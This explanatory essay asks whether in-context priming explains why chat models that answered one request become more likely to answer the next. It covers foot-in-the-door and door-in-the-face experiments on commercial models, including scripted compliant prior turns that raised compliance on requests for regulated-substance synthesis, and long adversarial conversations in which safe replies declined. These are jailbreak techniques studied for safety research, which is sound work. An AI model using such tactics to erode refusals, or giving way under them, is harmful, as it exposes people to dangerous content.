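# Does in-context priming explain why earlier compliance makes language models more likely to comply again?

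## What would it mean for priming to explain later compliance?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer users' requests and to refuse some of them. Researchers who study refusals usually report a compliance rate, which is the share of requests that a model answers instead of refusing. They usually also state who or what scored the responses, often a second model.

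That rate seems to depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Several groups have found that a model that has complied with one request is more likely to comply with the next. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites earlier work by Meincke and colleagues, who placed a pre-written compliant answer earlier in the conversation. The share of objectionable requests that GPT-5 mini did not refuse rose from 32.7% to 65.8%.

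Whether priming explains why a language model that has complied once is more likely to comply again depends on what "priming" means. In psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language, the word refers to people's tendency to build a sentence the same way as one they have just heard. A model's earlier compliance might prime later compliance in a similar way, but under one meaning of the word, saying so would explain almost nothing.

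### How a chat model reads a conversation

A language model receives a chat as a single text. Software joins the messages, adds markers that show where each party's turn begins, and splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes these models as continuing a sequence of tokens, whether or not they were trained for chat. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

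The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer who builds on Claude must by default resend the whole conversation with every request. (A newer option stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers, but that doesn't affect the argument here.) The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. So an earlier answer can affect a later one only because its tokens are part of the context, the text from which the model computes its next prediction. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) treats the model as a policy π, a rule that takes the history so far, H, as input and produces the next message.

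Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and update that list layer by layer. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. Within the layers, attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, which is how an earlier answer can affect a later one. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is a product of many small numbers, so researchers mostly work with its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Adding about 0.69 to the logarithm doubles the probability.

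Before any user talks to a model, developers adjust its weights so that it is much more likely to refuse a harmful request than to answer it. The model may still answer. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked, without any preamble, for the opinions that Jordan tested. An earlier turn in the conversation can change the probability of refusal, although it cannot undo the training.

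### Two senses of priming

In the narrow sense, priming means that a form or act becomes more likely to recur because it occurred, whatever it implies about the task. The standard example is structural priming, the tendency to reuse a recent sentence structure. English speakers can say "The woman gave the man the book" or "The woman gave the book to the man". After hearing, reading or producing one version (the prime), they are more likely to use its structure in an unrelated sentence (the target), although nothing about the new sentence calls for it. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, found the same tendency in text that language models generate.

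In the broad sense, priming is any change in behaviour that earlier text causes, including learning a task from examples. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) used the word this way for GPT-3, an early large model that could pick up a task from 32 labelled examples in its input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, had called the same ability in-context learning, in which the examples affect the model's predictions without changing its weights.

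In the broad sense, priming explains any rise in compliance that an earlier exchange causes. The model's weights are fixed, so the exchange can affect later compliance only as text in the context, which is all the broad sense requires. Saying that priming explains the rise therefore adds nothing to saying that the rise exists.

The narrow claim can be false. A model might answer the second request because the first exchange clarified what the user wanted, while merely having answered before had no effect.

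One might object that the two senses run together. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) treats structural priming as a kind of in-context learning in which the task is to repeat the structure found in the context. As a description that is fair enough. But an experimenter can still pull the two apart, by changing what the earlier text implies and leaving the repeated item alone. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, did this with 15 models of modest size. Their models had to classify words as living or nonliving, with some words coming up several times. The measure was the margin

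log P(correct label) − log P(incorrect label),

and priming was the growth of that margin from a word's first appearance to a later one. In one test Ren and Wang swapped the labels partway through, so that the earlier answers now pointed the wrong way. Three of seven base models (models without chat training) still did significantly better on words they had met before. None of the chat-trained models did.

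Sorting single words is very different from deciding whether to refuse a request. Still, the result is a reason for caution about assuming that priming in people or base models carries over to chat assistants. The effect of repetition that occurs regardless of what the repeated material implies seems to be weaker in chat assistants, and theirs is the compliance we want to explain.

*Response Attack* (Ziqi, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) calls the influence of a model's previous response "contextual priming", but the name does not establish the mechanism.

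### Three accounts and what they predict

Suppose a user asks a chat model to compare the inspection scores of three restaurants, and it does. The user then asks which of the three is the worst place to eat, and the model names one. Chat models are often reluctant to give such verdicts. Jordan asked nine models for one unflattering judgement about real institutions, and with no earlier conversation their compliance rates ranged from 3.7% to 58.8%. Why did the model comply this time?

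On the priming account, the model answers the second question because it has just answered the first. Giving the comparison makes another answer more likely, whether or not the comparison is useful for the second question.

The persona account starts from the view that a language model can continue the text of any character in its training data, and that chat training selects one of them, the Assistant. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) traces this view to earlier writers. Persona drift is a shift away from the Assistant over a conversation. Here the comparison might read like the work of a blunt food critic, and the model then keeps writing as the critic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives this idea some support by linking the default character to a direction in activation space along which models can drift.

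Instruction following is the least surprising of the three explanations, which may make it easy to forget. The user evidently wants to choose where to eat and the scores are already there, so the request now amounts to naming the lowest. Developers train models to follow instructions. In a version of its Model Spec that has since been replaced, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey users and developers except where a request falls into a category that requires refusal or a safe completion. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds guidance for underspecified instructions, whose details a model may have to fill in. Earlier turns are an obvious source of those details.

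Priming could mean that a model repeats compliance in general or compliance with harmful requests in particular, and anyone who proposes it as an explanation should say which before seeing the data. Dai and Patel (2026) make this choice explicit in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* They fill a context with N_b benign and N_h harmful demonstrations, each consisting of an earlier request and its answer. If the model picks up a generic rule that the assistant complies, only the total should matter, and the chance of complying with a new harmful request is some function f(N_b + N_h). If the content of the requests matters, the chance might instead be f(N_h), because the model answers harmless questions anyway and one more harmless answer gives it no new information.

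| | Priming (narrow sense) | Persona drift | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a harmless answer help? | Yes, if the model repeats answering as such; hardly, if it repeats answering that kind of request | No; it shows the usual Assistant at work and may even strengthen refusals | Only if it gives the next request a purpose or some material |
| Should a refusal breed refusals? | Yes | Yes, since refusing is in character | Only if the stated reason covers the next request |
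| Do wording and recency matter? | Yes, both | Less than tone, and the build-up over many turns | Wording where it changes the meaning; recency where a new instruction replaces an old one |
| What if the model's replies go but the user's messages stay? | Most of the effect should go too | Some should survive, because users can also draw a model out of character | Most should survive |

Some rows are more useful than others. If earlier refusals made later refusals more likely, that would support both priming and persona drift, so it can't distinguish them. The effect of an earlier harmless answer can, at least for the generic version of priming. Deleting the model's earlier replies is the best way to distinguish priming from instruction following.

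A compliance effect that persists over many turns does not rule out priming, because priming does not always fade with distance. Ren and Wang put up to 15 other items between two appearances of a word. The benefit from the first appearance did not fade in base models, though it did in most of the chat-trained models.

The accounts are also compatible. The mechanisms they describe may all contribute to a single answer, so the useful question is how much of the effect would disappear if one of them were removed.

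### Why a correlation between turns is not enough

In a collection of conversations, early compliance will correlate with later compliance, but this correlation may not be evidence that complying early had any effect.

Suppose a model has 1,000 conversations, each with two requests. In 500 of them, the user makes mild requests, and the model answers each with probability 90%. In the other 500, the user makes harsher requests, and the model answers each with probability 10%. We assume that the first reply has no influence on the second.

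| First request | Mild conversations | Harsh conversations | Second request answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 450 | 50 | 410 of 500 (82%) |
| Refused | 50 | 450 | 90 of 500 (18%) |

Early compliance causes none of the 64-percentage-point gap in later compliance. Most conversations in which the model complied early are mild, so early compliance indicates what kind of conversation it is. Among mild conversations, the model answers the second request 90% of the time whether or not it answered the first.

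Real data have this problem. Jordan cites a study of multilingual red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful answers out of a model. Attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the first response was a refusal. The refusal may have caused some of that drop, but some of it surely reflects the fact that models refuse the worst requests first, and we can't tell from these figures alone how much.

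Holding the harmful request constant removes part of the difficulty. In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) built dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns around the same harmful queries and found that unsafe answers became more common as the dialogues grew longer. This trend does not isolate the effect of earlier compliance, because longer dialogues also contain more of everything else, including persuasion from the user. Zhu and colleagues also edited refusals out of the dialogues by hand, so there is no comparison between a history of answers and a history of refusals.

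One needs to run the same final prompt again with and without the history, as *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) says of its own observational data. In the invented example, an experimenter could toss a coin to decide whether the first request gets an answer or a refusal. Each group would then contain about 250 mild and 250 harsh conversations, and the model would answer half of the second requests in both groups, so the gap would disappear.

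A language model starts every conversation fresh, so researchers can test the same request after every history. This improves on random assignment, which studies of people need because a person can't be returned to the state they were in before an earlier request. Jordan ran 60 requests this way on nine models, ten times per condition. Answering a harmless factual question on the same topic first lowered compliance on every model, by 3.7 to 34.5 points. An earlier refusal on an unrelated topic lowered it significantly on five models and raised it on two, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. These results show that the sign of a correlation is weak evidence about the direction of an effect. The numbers may not carry over to requests for dangerous instructions, because all 60 requests asked for the same sort of opinion.

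Even this design changes two things at once, because Jordan obtained answers and refusals by varying the user's opening message. To change only the reply, an experimenter has to write it. This is easy to do, since Anthropic states that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. The experimenter can then follow the same opening request with an answer in one run and a refusal in another, so selection cannot explain a difference in later compliance.

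The drawback of scripting the earlier compliance is that the model did not write it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly sure of one. Each of five large chat models had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading another model's replies to the same prompts. The difference was close to zero in the smallest models tested and grew with model size. A scripted reply that complies with a request the model would have refused is very unlike the model's own writing, and part of its influence may come from that mismatch.

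The deletion test has its own difficulties, although it clearly detects some effect of the earlier reply. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method. With its earlier reply in the context, the model carried a setting from the old code into the new and introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was removed. Instruction following does not explain the mistake, since the user had asked for a change.

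In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,973 conversations, keeping the users' messages but replacing every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged". Scores on the final task, measured from 0 to 1, rose by 0.027 on average, but they rose by 0.223 on tasks that require calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming. The shorter context was not the reason, because a filler as long as the original replies had almost the same effect on a subset of the conversations. The scores measure correctness on tasks, so they apply to refusals only by analogy.

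A placeholder may not be neutral, either. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots but kept the repeated words in place, repetition still helped base models about 15% as much as before, but it had a harmful effect in seven of the eight chat-trained models. If deleting an earlier answer reduces compliance, the cause may be the missing answer or the odd-looking gap it leaves.

A replay also reuses the user's original messages. Li and colleagues point out that a real user might have written something else if the earlier replies had been different. For example, a user who is refused may soften the next request or give up. The replay leaves out any part of the effect that comes from how the user reacts.

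## Does earlier compliance make later compliance more likely?

The experiments on language models take their hypotheses, and often their procedures, from older psychological research on people. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether people who grant a small favour are more likely to grant a large one later, and have found that they are, with some qualifications.

### The foot-in-the-door effect in people

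Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, telephoned women in California and asked a few questions about the soaps they used at home. Three days later they called again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards and listing every product in them. Of the women who had answered the questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who received only the second call. Psychologists call this increase in compliance after a small first request the foot-in-the-door effect.

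Two more groups help to show which part of the first call mattered. Among women who agreed to answer the questions but never heard them, 33.3% later agreed to the visit. Among those who only listened to the caller introduce the organisation, 27.8% did. So contact with the caller had little effect, and promising to help had only slightly more. Most of the rise came with actually answering the questions. Research on language models has few comparisons of this kind, which is a weakness.

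In a second experiment, the large request was to put up a big, ugly road-safety sign in the front garden. Only 16.7% of people agreed when they had received no earlier request. About 76% agreed if they had earlier accepted a small road-safety sign, and about 47% if they had signed a petition for a different cause. Agreement rose in both groups even though a different person made the second request two weeks later. In people, then, complying with one request seems to make later compliance more likely in general, and more so when the two requests are alike.

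Later experiments usually found a much smaller effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the literature and found a correlation of .17 between hearing the small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agree to the large request, that correlation means about 58% of those who heard the small request first agree, compared with 42% of those who didn't. The technique also worked only for prosocial requests, which excludes most of the requests that chat models refuse.

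The effect can reverse depending on when the second request comes and who makes it. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the second request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person made it. Earlier agreement increased compliance except when the same person asked again immediately. In that case, people agreed less often than a control group that heard only the large request. In a chat, the same user also asks again immediately, so the human literature gives no strong reason to expect a chat model's compliance to rise.

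*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies six processes that might make people more likely to comply again, including self-perception (people who help conclude that they are helpful), consistency, commitment and conformity. It does not offer priming as the explanation. The processes it identifies mostly involve what people infer about themselves or feel bound to do. They also have to last for days between requests, whereas a language model keeps nothing once the earlier text has left its context. Even if earlier compliance has a similar effect on models, the causes could differ from those in people.

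### One answered request before a harder one

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues published the largest test on chat models, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. Their prompts used seven principles of persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, and each was paired with a control prompt that left the principle out. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in total. Average compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

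Anything short of a refusal counted towards the 35.3% and 51.3% averages, including partial answers that named ingredients but withheld quantities or temperatures. Another language model scored the responses. According to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), human raters checked a random sample of 70 conversations, and their scores correlated with the scoring model's at about .73.

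Six of the seven principles don't involve earlier compliance, so the 16-point average is of little use for our question. The seventh, commitment, is a foot-in-the-door test. The user first asks about an easier substance of the same kind, the conversation contains a full answer, and the user then makes the target request. Across the three models, compliance rose from 47% to 83%, the largest increase for any principle.

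Jordan reports separate figures for each model, and the gains vary. GPT-5 mini rose 33 points, close to the average, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 26.2% to 86.1%. Haiku 4.5 gained only 15.9 points, and commitment ranked fifth of the seven principles on that model. Its gain may be small because it had little room to rise. If the pooled and separate figures use the same measure, Haiku 4.5 must already have complied about 82% of the time with no earlier exchange, so it could gain at most 18 points.

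In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the control conversation contains only the target request. They describe their control prompts as matched in length, tone and context, but this one isn't. The commitment version adds an earlier question from the user, a compliant answer, a chemical subject already under discussion and a good deal of text, any of which might raise compliance. Freedman and Fraser had a group who only heard the caller's introduction. The equivalent here would be the same opening question followed by a refusal or an empty acknowledgement. Without that control, we can attribute the 36-point rise to the whole exchange, but we can't tell how much of it came from the model's answer.

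This matters more because other changes in wording also have large effects. Average compliance with the control prompts for the seven principles ranged from 19% to 57%, with the same models and the same six substances. That gap is about as large as the commitment effect, even though nobody designed the control prompts to persuade.

An earlier version of the research shows the same problem in a more extreme form. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, and asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated anaesthetic. The commitment condition raised compliance from 18.8% to 100% for the insult and from 0.7% to 100% for the drug. But the model also complied with the same drug question 99.9% of the time with the control prompt for a different principle, which contained no earlier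 answer. Since a few neutral words could remove the refusals, the increase is weak evidence that earlier compliance has a special effect.

The 2025 experiment also happens to include a condition somewhat like Freedman and Fraser's group who promised to help and did nothing further. In the control prompt for scarcity, the user asked whether the model could help with a task, the model agreed, and the user then made the real request. After this exchange, GPT-4o mini gave the insult 13.2% of the time, slightly less than the 18.8% when the user simply asked for it. For the drug question, it complied 47.9% of the time in the two-turn control, far more than the 0.7% for the bare question. The prompts differ in other ways, so I wouldn't put much weight on either number, but they are a reason not to treat a bare request as a neutral baseline.

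Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text that people follow through on their commitments, and that training on human feedback then rewards cooperative replies. That may well be how the tendency to comply again arose, but it doesn't explain what happens inside a conversation. Training could have produced a habit of repeating recent acts or playing consistent characters, or a good sense of what a user wants next.

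Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models, if they detect a persuasion tactic, "will rebel against it and do the opposite". This counts against a purely mechanical explanation, because such a reaction depends on how the model interprets the purpose of the earlier text. However, the remark is about persuasion in general, and they do not report this reaction for the commitment condition in particular.

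### What happens over a hundred turns

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, looked beyond a single earlier answer to what happens when a user keeps asking. They tested three models whose weights are public. A second copy of each model played a user who pursued one harmful goal throughout the conversation, concerning either specialised medical advice or weapons. A separate program, Llama Guard 4, labelled each message safe or unsafe.

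They counted depth in messages. The opening prompt is depth 0 and the assistant speaks at every odd depth, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. Up to depth 11, they followed every branch of a tree in which each speaker produced two alternative messages at each turn, and they repeated this with ten random seeds. The tree doubles in size with every message, so for longer conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and goal.

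| Model | Goal | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell in all six cases, from 85–100% at the start to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. The average share across the six cases fell by 47 points over the first six replies and by another 19 points over the next forty-five.

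Repeated attempts alone can't produce this pattern. Rolling a die more times makes it more likely that a six will come up at some point, but the hundredth roll is no more likely to be a six than the first. Each percentage in the table covers only the replies at one depth, so the percentages would stay level if every attempt had the same chance of success. Something in the conversation must have changed before the later replies.

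Salmani and Lewis also classified the simulated user's messages, and found that these became safer overall while the assistant's replies became less safe. Beyond a depth of about 30 to 40, roughly half or more of the user's messages were classified as safe for most of the remaining conversation. If the assistant responded only to the harm visible in the latest message, its replies should have become safer too. They take the continued decline as a sign that the conversation history affects its replies, and suggest that the assistant's earlier concessions may reinforce later ones.

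It is reasonable to suspect that earlier compliance makes later compliance more likely, but Salmani and Lewis's experiment can't confirm it because the user kept pressing throughout. A user can ask for the next part of a harmful answer with a short request to continue that looks harmless by itself, so a safer label doesn't mean less pressure. The user's messages also depended on the assistant's replies, since a concession invites a follow-up and a refusal invites another approach. User messages and replies accumulated together, reaching fifty-one messages and fifty earlier replies by depth 101. Salmani and Lewis say that they do not isolate the effect of conversation length, of the user's accumulated messages or of the model's previous replies.

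Another difficulty is that Llama Guard is the only classifier used to label unsafe content on both sides of the conversation. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an increasingly adversarial context may influence a classifier that is given the full exchange. Llama Guard might therefore label a vague reply unsafe at depth 80 but safe at depth 1. I doubt this could account for a fall from 100% to 22%, though it could exaggerate one. Showing that earlier compliance makes later compliance more likely would require rerunning the late turns with the user's messages unchanged and the assistant's concessions replaced by refusals.

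### After a refusal, and after a harmless answer

Jordan approached the question from the opposite side, using the door-in-the-face technique. A person makes a request so large that the other refuses, then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. As with the foot in the door, the average effect is modest. *50-Year Review of the Door-in-the-Face Message Strategy* (Feeley, 2025) found that the technique had a correlation of .14 with agreeing to the request, across 89 comparisons, and .08 with doing what was asked, across 53.

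The technique is useful here because it should fail if models simply tend to repeat what they have just done. A refusal should then produce more refusals.

Jordan put the 60 requests for an unflattering opinion (which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems, for example) to the nine models in four conditions:

- **Cold:** the target request is the whole conversation.
- **Harmless answer:** the user first asks a factual question on the same topic, such as what services advertising agencies offer, and the model answers.
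- **Own refusal:** the user first asks for a much larger version. The model must rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagrees a fool. It usually declines, and the user then makes the target request.
- **Unrelated refusal:** the user first makes one of the other large requests, on a different topic.

The model wrote the earlier replies itself, which avoids the problem with scripted replies. Two judge models from other companies scored each final answer without seeing the earlier turns, and an answer counted as compliant only if both judged it compliant. Jordan collected the unrelated refusals alongside a new set of cold conversations, so the last column below shows the change from that second baseline, in percentage points.

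| Model | Cold | After a harmless answer | After refusing the larger request | Change after an unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +16.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +0.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +10.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | −6.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −23.8 |
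| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −11.8 |

The harmless answer is the closest thing in this experiment to a small favour already granted, and it lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The drop was statistically significant on seven of them. The other two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, almost never complied even without it. If answering one request generally made models more likely to answer the next, compliance would have risen on all nine.

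The effect of refusing the larger request depended on the model. Compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% for Opus 5 but fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both received the same requests. The change for Opus 5 exceeded the change for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 of the 60 requests. Model size and recency don't explain the difference, since Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5 but gained less, and compliance fell for the largest OpenAI and Google models.

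The results are more consistent across models when we compare the two kinds of refusal. All nine models complied more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 22.8 points and was significant on seven models. This fits poorly with a simple repetition account. If one refusal made another more likely merely by being in the context, refusing nearly the same request should reduce later compliance at least as much as refusing an unrelated one.

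Jordan proposes that a model keeps to the scope of what it last said. Suppose it declines to rank every advertising agency because no objective ranking exists. That reason doesn't cover a request for one opinion, so the model can give the opinion without contradicting itself. If it declines to write something because the content would be harmful, the same objection applies to a shorter version. The reasons models gave fit this proposal fairly well. Two coding agents independently classed 53 of 60 cold refusals as admissions that the model would only be guessing, and classed none as moral objections.

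Results from a second set of requests are consistent with this. Jordan took prompts from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, most of them requests for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model gained significantly from the retreat on these requests. Opus 5, which had gained 36.5 points on the opinion requests, scored 13.3 points lower after a refusal than without one, although with only 30 requests the true effect could be zero. When Jordan had 265 such requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the topic instead of the usable content, the models answered 263 of them every time, without any earlier turn. This suggests that what a request asks for matters much more than what came before it.

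The scope explanation is still an inference from behaviour, and it doesn't explain why an unrelated refusal should raise compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. Jordan suggests that declining something extreme may make the next request look reasonable by contrast. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same contrast has no effect on Gemini. People sometimes resist the technique because they notice it, but none of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned any persuasion tactic, so there is no sign that the models whose compliance fell had noticed the technique.

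As Jordan points out, the design also lacks a condition with a harmless question on a different topic from the target. The harmless question was always on the same topic as the target, and the unrelated refusal was always on a different one. When compliance falls after an unrelated refusal, the cause may be the refusal or the abrupt change of subject. The same gap weakens the argument against repetition that I drew from the two kinds of refusal, because only the refusal of the larger request stayed on the target's topic.

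The opinion requests were all in English, and a model wrote most of them. Eight of the nine systems were commercial versions that their developers can change without notice, so the figures describe the systems as they were in August 2026. I expect the exact percentages to become outdated quickly. The disagreement between models is harder to dismiss because it would remain if any one of them changed.

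### Two opposite results from the same model

Both sets of experiments included GPT-5 mini, and Jordan chose the same dated version that Meincke and colleagues had tested. An earlier answer doubled the model's compliance in one set and cut it by three-quarters in the other.

| | Meincke and colleagues | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier exchange | An easier request of the same kind, with a scripted compliant answer | A factual question on the same topic, with the model's own answer |
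| Target request | How to make a regulated substance | One unflattering opinion about an institution |
| Compliance without the exchange | 32.7% | 46.0% |
| Compliance with it | 65.8% | 11.5% |
| What counts as compliance | Any answer short of refusal, as judged by GPT-5 mini | A full answer, as judged by two models from other companies |

The control is a bare request in both experiments, so it can't explain why the effects have opposite signs. Scoring might contribute. If a harmless question led GPT-5 mini to hedge where it would otherwise have answered plainly, the response would count as a failure under Jordan's rule and a success under the looser one. But the other two models tested in both experiments also moved in opposite directions. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 26.2% to 86.1% after the scripted answer and fell from 14.2% to 3.7% after the harmless question. Haiku 4.5 gained 15.9 points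 after the scripted answer and lost 29.5 after the harmless question.

So earlier compliance makes later compliance more likely when the two requests are alike. If they are not, the model may become less likely to comply, and how much less depends on the later request. On the benchmark requests, Jordan found that a harmless question beforehand either had no effect or made compliance slightly more likely.

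This rules out the broadest version of the priming account, in which any act of answering encourages another. Models may still repeat compliance with a particular kind of request, which Dai and Patel's mixed demonstrations test more directly. Models may also repeat the manner of their earlier answers. A question about the services of advertising agencies gets a neutral, informative answer, and a model that continued in that manner would be reluctant to name the worst agency. The drop of 34.5 points would then itself be a kind of priming. The persona account predicts the same drop, though, because the neutral answer is evidence that the ordinary Assistant is responding.

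Neither experiment had a model give one unflattering opinion and then asked it for another, but Jordan's data contain a rough substitute. Opus 5 sometimes delivered much of the ranking in the larger request instead of refusing outright. In those cases it then gave the smaller opinion at least 97% of the time, compared with 42.3% after a clean refusal. The gap is large, but it is a correlation and may not show that complying with one request makes the model more likely to comply with a similar one. Opus 5 presumably complied with the rankings it found least objectionable, and it may have been more willing to give the smaller opinion in those cases anyway.

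## What is structural priming, and do language models show it?

The compliance experiments don't show whether a model that has given one unflattering opinion is more likely to give another merely because it gave the first. Structural priming is a well-studied case of this kind of repetition. Psychologists have measured it in people for forty years, and researchers have since run much the same tests on language models. We can use their results to predict how compliance would behave if it were primed in the same way as sentence structure.

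### Repeated structures in human speech

Kathryn Bock demonstrated structural priming in 1986 with tasks disguised as a memory test, which gave participants no reason to imitate the sentences they heard. *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence* recounts that people who had just heard a passive sentence were more likely to describe a picture with another passive, such as "The church is being struck by lightning" instead of "The lightning is striking the church".

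Martin Pickering and Holly Branigan (1998) asked people to complete sentence fragments about giving and showing. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the fragments. "The racing driver gave the helpful mechanic ..." leads people to use the double-object form, in which the recipient comes right after the verb ("The patient showed the nurse his hand"). "The racing driver gave the torn overall ..." leads them to use the prepositional form, in which the recipient follows "to" or "for" ("The patient showed his hand to the nurse"). Participants then completed "The patient showed ...", which allows either form, and they tended to repeat the form they had just used. This tendency was much stronger when the first fragment also contained "showed", an increase psycholinguists call the lexical boost.

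A 2016 meta-analysis by Mahowald and colleagues estimates the size of both effects in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. On average, a prime multiplied the odds of its structure by 1.67 when prime and target shared no words, and by 3.26 when they did. People who would otherwise use a structure half the time would use it about 63% of the time after a prime without shared words, and about 77% of the time after one with them. The effect is moderate and dependable. Tooley and Brehm (2025), in *Putting the prime in priming*, list replications in children, in bilinguals moving between languages and in people with amnesia. The amnesia result suggests that speakers need not remember the prime to repeat its structure.

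Structural priming seems to last longer than the lexical boost. According to *Structural Priming Treatment in Aphasia*, one influential experiment found that priming survived eight unrelated sentences between prime and target, whereas the lexical boost began to fade after two. Newer studies, some of which recorded brain activity, have detected the boost after several sentences, so the difference may be smaller than that experiment suggested. Priming also accumulates. *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (2019) describes experiments in which sentences became steadily easier to process as people encountered more sentences with the same structure.

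A third regularity, which psycholinguists call the inverse frequency effect, is that a rare or surprising prime has a larger effect than an expected one. In English, "pay" usually takes a double object and "send" usually takes a preposition. So "The man paid the money to the woman" is more surprising than "The man sent the money to the woman", and it makes people more likely to use a preposition in their next sentence.

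### Two theories of why people do it

*Structural Priming and Inverse Preference Effects in L2 Grammaticality Judgment and Production* gives residual activation and implicit learning as the two leading explanations of structural priming. In the residual activation theory, which goes back to Pickering and Branigan, a structure stays active in memory for a short while after use and is easier to reuse during that time. The implicit learning theory, which Chang, Dell and Bock set out in 2006, treats priming as a by-product of prediction. In this theory, people constantly predict how a sentence will continue and adjust their expectations when they are wrong, and bigger errors lead to bigger adjustments.

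Only the learning theory predicts the inverse frequency effect, as Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) explain in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* A small invented example shows why. Suppose someone hears a double-object sentence, and let p be the probability that they gave to that structure once they had heard the verb. A simple error-driven rule raises the logarithm of the odds of the structure by

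η(1 − p),

where η is a constant that sets the speed of learning. Take η = 0.5. If the verb made a double object very likely (p = 0.9), the rule adds 0.05. If the verb made it unlikely (p = 0.2), the rule adds 0.40. Now let the person describe something with a different verb, one with which they would choose either structure half the time. Their chance of using a double object rises to 51% after the expected prime and to 60% after the surprising one.

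Residual activation adds the same amount in both cases, because in this theory the strength of the activation doesn't depend on how surprising the sentence was. If it adds 0.2, the chance of a double object is 55% whichever verb came first.

To detect the inverse frequency effect, one has to vary how surprising the prime is while keeping the target, including its verb, the same. Otherwise, a rare structure can show a large proportional rise just because it starts from a low base. A structure that starts at 2% doubles by reaching 4%, while one that starts at 60% cannot double.

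The learning theory has its own weakness, the lexical boost. In two studies with adults, repeating the verb increased priming by 34% and 23%. *Aligning Developmental and Processing Accounts of Implicit and Statistical Learning* argues that gradual learning cannot produce jumps this large, because a learner that changed so much after one sentence would risk overwriting what it already knew. Chang and colleagues therefore added a separate, short-lived memory for the words of the prime. In the combined account, slow learning explains the inverse frequency effect and the long persistence of priming, while the short-lived memory explains the boost and why it fades early.

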